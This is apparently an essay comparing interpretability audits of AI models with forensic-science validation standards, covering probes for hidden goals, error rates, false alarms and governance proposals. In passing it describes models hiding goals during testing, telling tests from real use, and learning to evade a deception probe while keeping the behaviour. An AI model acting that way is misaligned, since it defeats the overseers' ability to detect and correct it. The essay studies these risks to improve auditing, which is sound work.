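The headline figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. When size is held fixed and left out of the statement, the flip rate drops to 27 percent. The study also covers one small model and one task, and Anthropic's published audit findings came from other tools.

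Forensic science and interpretability both involve expert judgment, but its effects are much easier to measure in interpretability. Auditors can rerun their software with thousands of different settings, and could report how many of the defensible ones support their finding, whereas nobody could test one fingerprint examiner with thousands of different working habits.

### Experiments on the model itself

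Probably the most important difference between the two fields is that an auditor can experiment on the model, while a bitemark examiner cannot have the attacker bite again under controlled conditions. The auditor can rerun the model with one sentence of its input changed, disable part of it, or train a hidden goal into a copy and see whether a probe finds it.

But firearms examiners can also experiment by firing the suspect gun as often as they like, and they did so for decades before anyone ran a properly designed study of their accuracy. Test shots show what marks a gun leaves, but the examiner still has to judge whether it fired the bullet from the scene. Similarly, rerunning a model gives the auditor more data but doesn't reveal whether the model has a goal that no test has brought out.

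Known-answer models come closer to settling that question, provided they resemble the models being audited. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they do. It compares models' activations before and after training on narrow subjects, such as cake baking and Roman concrete, and finds clear traces of the subject in the difference. The traces remained visible even when the finetuned model was compared with the base model, which had not had chat training. A tool that succeeds on such models may be detecting recent narrow training rather than a hidden goal.

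*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) adds to the evidence that results depend on the training method. *How to train your model organism* recommends making model organisms more realistic, for instance by blending their weights with those of the original model. But it warns that its measures of realism are only proxies, and researchers could end up optimising for them instead of realism.

Validation of interpretability tools also goes out of date faster than validation in forensics. The FBI's 2011 fingerprint study is still informative because people's fingerprints have not changed since then. But a developer may release several models in a year, and their activations can differ enough that a probe or feature label validated on one is inaccurate on the next. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that these tools can fail silently. A feature that no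 longer tracks its concept produces no error message, and the auditor may mistake its inactivity for a clean result.

Unlike guns, models can also adapt to the test. If developers penalise a model when a probe flags it, the model may learn to avoid the flag while keeping the behaviour. The error rate researchers measured before that training would then be too low.

Auditors have much better means of measuring accuracy than bitemark examiners had, but they have to use them more often. The forensic standard still applies to interpretability. Because auditors can meet it more easily, a missing error rate is harder to defend.

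### Readers who trust too much or too little

Developers have a stake in clearing their own models, much as police laboratories have a stake in solving cases. The last part of premise 3, that readers cannot check the findings, is harder to assess.

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, the auditor, write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For some reports, the auditor received internal evidence, such as autoencoder labels, showing how a second model had processed the passage. For others, Yoo swapped in the internal evidence from a different passage without telling the auditor. The auditor cited the swapped evidence almost as often as the genuine evidence (9.7 versus 10.1 times per report).

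Five human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports with swapped evidence as largely correct about the policy but seriously misusing evidence. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The reports were mostly right because the auditor could read the passage itself. A stronger auditor might have noticed the swap. But anyone who judged the reports by how sensible they sounded would not have known that the internal evidence came from another case.

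Automated checks have the same problem. Lan and colleagues built a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence for each item on a list. Such a tool can catch an omission, but someone still has to confirm that the evidence is relevant.

Jurors tended to overestimate the accuracy of forensic methods, whereas executives may give too little weight to a warning from an interpretability method. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade people to take strong action, even if the method is very well supported. If a deception probe gives a suspicious score but nobody can point to anything harmful the model did, executives will probably not withdraw the model.

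The same people have an incentive to accept a low score from the same probe, because it lets them go ahead. So the forensic worry that readers will trust evidence too much applies best to findings that clear a model. When a finding warns of a problem, the danger may be that readers ignore it even though it is sound.

### Excluding evidence at a trial and before a release

If a judge excludes weak forensic evidence, the prosecution has to rely on its other evidence, and a guilty defendant may go free. Criminal law accepts that risk to protect the innocent. Some practitioners told PCAST that excluding bitemark evidence could make convictions harder. PCAST replied that the right solution was to develop valid methods, not to admit invalid ones.

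A rule that excluded all untested interpretability findings would protect people in some cases and endanger them in others. Excluding a finding that a model is safe leaves the developer with less support for releasing it, which favours caution. But excluding a warning gives the developer one less reason to hold back, so a dangerous model may reach the public.

PCAST's report contains the beginnings of a better rule. Police may use exploratory approaches as well as established science to work out who committed a crime, but evidence offered to convict someone must meet a higher standard. PCAST added that even investigative methods should rest on sound science, to avoid false accusations. It did not develop this further, and wrote in its addendum that the report did not address the use of forensic methods in investigations.

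A warning about a model usually opens an investigation, so auditors could reasonably act on one even if the method's error rates are still uncertain. They would need a record of how they produced it and some evidence that the method does better than chance. A finding that clears a model helps close the inquiry, often for good, so the method behind it needs a measured sensitivity high enough for the decision. Treating a warning as proof, for example to announce that a model is deceptive or to abandon it permanently, also requires a measured false positive rate.

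The reconstructed conclusion is therefore too broad. When an untested finding clears a model, the precedent supports not counting it towards release, but it gives no good reason to ignore an untested warning.

After an accident, the precedent may apply directly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes auditing before release from investigating an incident, where findings must withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. A company might defend itself by showing that a deception probe's scores stayed low throughout the incident. In an American federal court, expert testimony about those scores would have to satisfy Rule 702.

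### What false alarms cost

Auditors who accept weaker evidence for warnings will get more false alarms. Suppose a flagged model has a real problem with probability *p*, an investigation would find and fix the problem with probability *d*, the problem would otherwise do harm *H*, and the investigation costs *K*. Investigating is then worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *K*

In the hypothetical audit, 2 percent of models have a hidden goal, and a flag raises that probability to about 25 percent. If investigations succeed half the time, investigating a flagged model is worthwhile whenever the harm from a hidden goal is more than about eight times the cost of investigating. Most people would put the harm from a model that sabotages its developer far above that.

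Suppose the detector flags honest and dishonest models equally often. The probability that a flagged model is dishonest stays at 2 percent, and the harm has to exceed 100 times the cost. Harm that large could still justify an investigation, but it would equally justify investigating every unflagged model. So before auditors use a method for leads, they should at least test it roughly, for example on a few known-answer models and some harmless copies.

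A developer that tests ten honest models a year can expect a false alarm about every two years if the false positive rate is 5 percent, and five a year if it is 50 percent. Each false alarm may delay a release and take researchers away from other safety work, and people who have investigated several will probably take the next warning less seriously.

False alarms can do more lasting damage if a developer responds by retraining a harmless model until the probe stops flagging it. The retraining would make the model no safer and would teach it to avoid the probe. A high rate of false alarms also penalises the companies that test most thoroughly, since a competitor that runs no probes will never have to delay a release over a false alarm.

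An auditor can do more as the evidence gets stronger. They might begin by reading the flagged transcripts and checking the feature's label on other text, which could take a day. If these checks don't rule out the warning, the auditor can look for an input on which the model does something clearly harmful, as Redwood Research suggests. The auditor should record how hard they searched, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned.

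Always requiring behavioural proof would go too far, because a model might act on a hidden goal only in a situation that testers cannot reproduce. Internal evidence would be most valuable in such cases. Redwood Research mentions advance commitments as another way to get a response. A developer could promise to restrict a model if a probe with known error rates scores it above a stated threshold, and outsiders could then see whether the developer kept the promise.

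### How much weight the position papers give to internal evidence

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal evidence is useful but should not be the deciding condition for deploying an AI system. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains reach decisions, and relies instead on exams, supervision, liability and the power to stop them from practising. Konrad and colleagues want similar safeguards for AI, with approval for a particular use rather than for a model in general.

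They propose six conditions. The use must have a defined scope, and someone must be able to check the outputs. After release there must be monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if it does not, and the overall result is the lowest of the six:

result = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆)

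A single zero blocks deployment. Existing rules often leave gaps of this kind. For example, one review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States found that only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

On this view, even a probe with a very low measured error rate would not be a sufficient basis for deciding whether to deploy a system, because it would not show who is responsible or how anyone could appeal. This is a sensible objection to "until" in the reconstructed conclusion, because the word suggests that measured accuracy would be enough.

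The comparison with surgeons suits medical software and credit scoring, which are among the paper's main examples, better than it suits a model that might hide a dangerous goal. Patients' outcomes are mostly visible, and a surgeon who does badly can lose the right to practise before harming many more people. Few surgeons behave well only during exams, as a model hiding a dangerous goal might. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect such goals.

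They still doubt that it should decide the matter, and cite *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which found, in a clinical setting, a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model's internal activity revealed about hazards and what its outputs revealed. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model does not give control over it. But an auditor mainly wants to detect problems, and the study suggests using a probe as an independent monitor that flags likely errors for a person to review. The gap is arguably a reason to examine the model's internal activity, because the outputs alone revealed much less.

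In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and found that these often presume evidence that independent evaluators cannot obtain. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability or a measurable bias, but not that it has no hidden goal, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. A clean result is equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

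They don't think interpretability can fill the gap yet, and propose a pilot. For a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, the developer would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts when the refusal applies;
- an experiment that identifies the components whose removal weakens the refusal;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

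An outside evaluator would rerun all three on sealed hardware, apply minimum thresholds that the developer cannot lower, and publish the result even if the evidence failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for probes and smaller experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models.

The independent thresholds and mandatory publication would prevent much of what went wrong with the DNA-mixture standard. But the threshold for the probe is less demanding than it looks. It must have an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one at least 95 percent of the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1 percent is

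Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.99)) = Φ(2.33 − 2.33) = 50%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe could therefore pass while missing half of the positive cases. Seth and Sankarapu took the threshold from published results for a deception probe, apparently the one whose detection rate fell sharply after Cooney and colleagues corrected its alarm setting. A minimum sensitivity at a stated false positive rate would be more useful to an auditor.

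The pilot also excludes the claims that are hardest to verify. It covers only properties that evaluators can check on test cases, such as refusals, while the paper's main criticism is that nobody can verify the absence of hidden goals. A successful pilot would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but not how often a probe misses a goal that nobody planted.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their plan is that it could replace weak behavioural assurance with equally weak internal assurance. They answer that agreement between three kinds of evidence is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. That is true to the extent that the three can fail for different reasons, but all of them depend on reading the same model's activations. They also say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support, which is close to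 what PCAST told forensic examiners.

The same two researchers had been more optimistic a year earlier. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argued that interpretability could supply the evidence for private governance, by which they meant outside audits, certification, insurance and purchasing rules. They wanted developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separable parts and permanent records linking decisions to internal circuits. An insurer could then examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are before setting a premium.

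Insurers might be better gatekeepers than judges, because an insurer that trusts a bad method has to pay for the accidents the method misses. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and nobody has a useful record of losses from hidden goals. Certification could repeat the problems of accredited crime laboratories if certifiers check that auditors follow a procedure but not that the results are accurate. Sengupta and colleagues themselves warn of "explanation theater", meaning convincing explanations that don't hold up under scrutiny, and of researchers who see the patterns they expect. They suggest starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models.

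*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements and concludes that current methods fail two critical ones. The methods cannot automatically find the relevant circuits in large models, and they cannot faithfully translate those circuits into domain experts' terms while stating how much of the model the explanation covers.

Barez and colleagues also want auditors to state how much of a model's computation they examined. An analysis that covers 30 percent could miss a deception circuit in the other 70 percent, so the auditor should claim only that the method found none in the part examined. Stating coverage would make reports more honest, but it would not establish sensitivity, because a probe could read every activation in a model and still miss most hidden goals. In their overview of safety applications, Barez and colleagues list recall (another name for sensitivity)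 and real cases as the priorities for auditing.

### When the other evidence is weak too

A developer could object, with good factual basis, that this holds interpretability to a standard that behavioural tests don't meet. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real use, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, notes that people usually infer alignment from passed tests without analysing that inference, and formally examines what test data could ever establish. Li and colleagues applied a six-point review to their own checks of safety benchmarks, and none of the results qualified as confirmatory.

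But the weakness of behavioural tests does not improve a probe, just as eyewitness error does not make bitemark comparison more accurate. The objection does establish that behavioural tests should meet the same standard when developers use them to clear a model. An auditor should have to say how often a test suite catches models with known hidden goals, including models that can recognise a test.

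Two weak kinds of evidence can be useful together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model would pass the behavioural tests whether or not it had a hidden goal, so the auditor learns nothing from them. A negative result from a probe that misses half of hidden goals but rarely flags models without one would still make a hidden goal less likely. The auditor can calculate how much less likely only if somebody has measured the probe's error rates on similar models.

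If neither kind of evidence is good enough, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. A court acquits when it lacks reliable evidence of guilt, because the prosecution bears that burden. A developer that must show its model is safe would have to delay the release, or limit the model's access and abilities enough that a failure could do little harm. If critics must show that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it on the same evidence, and a better standard for findings that a model is safe would change very little.
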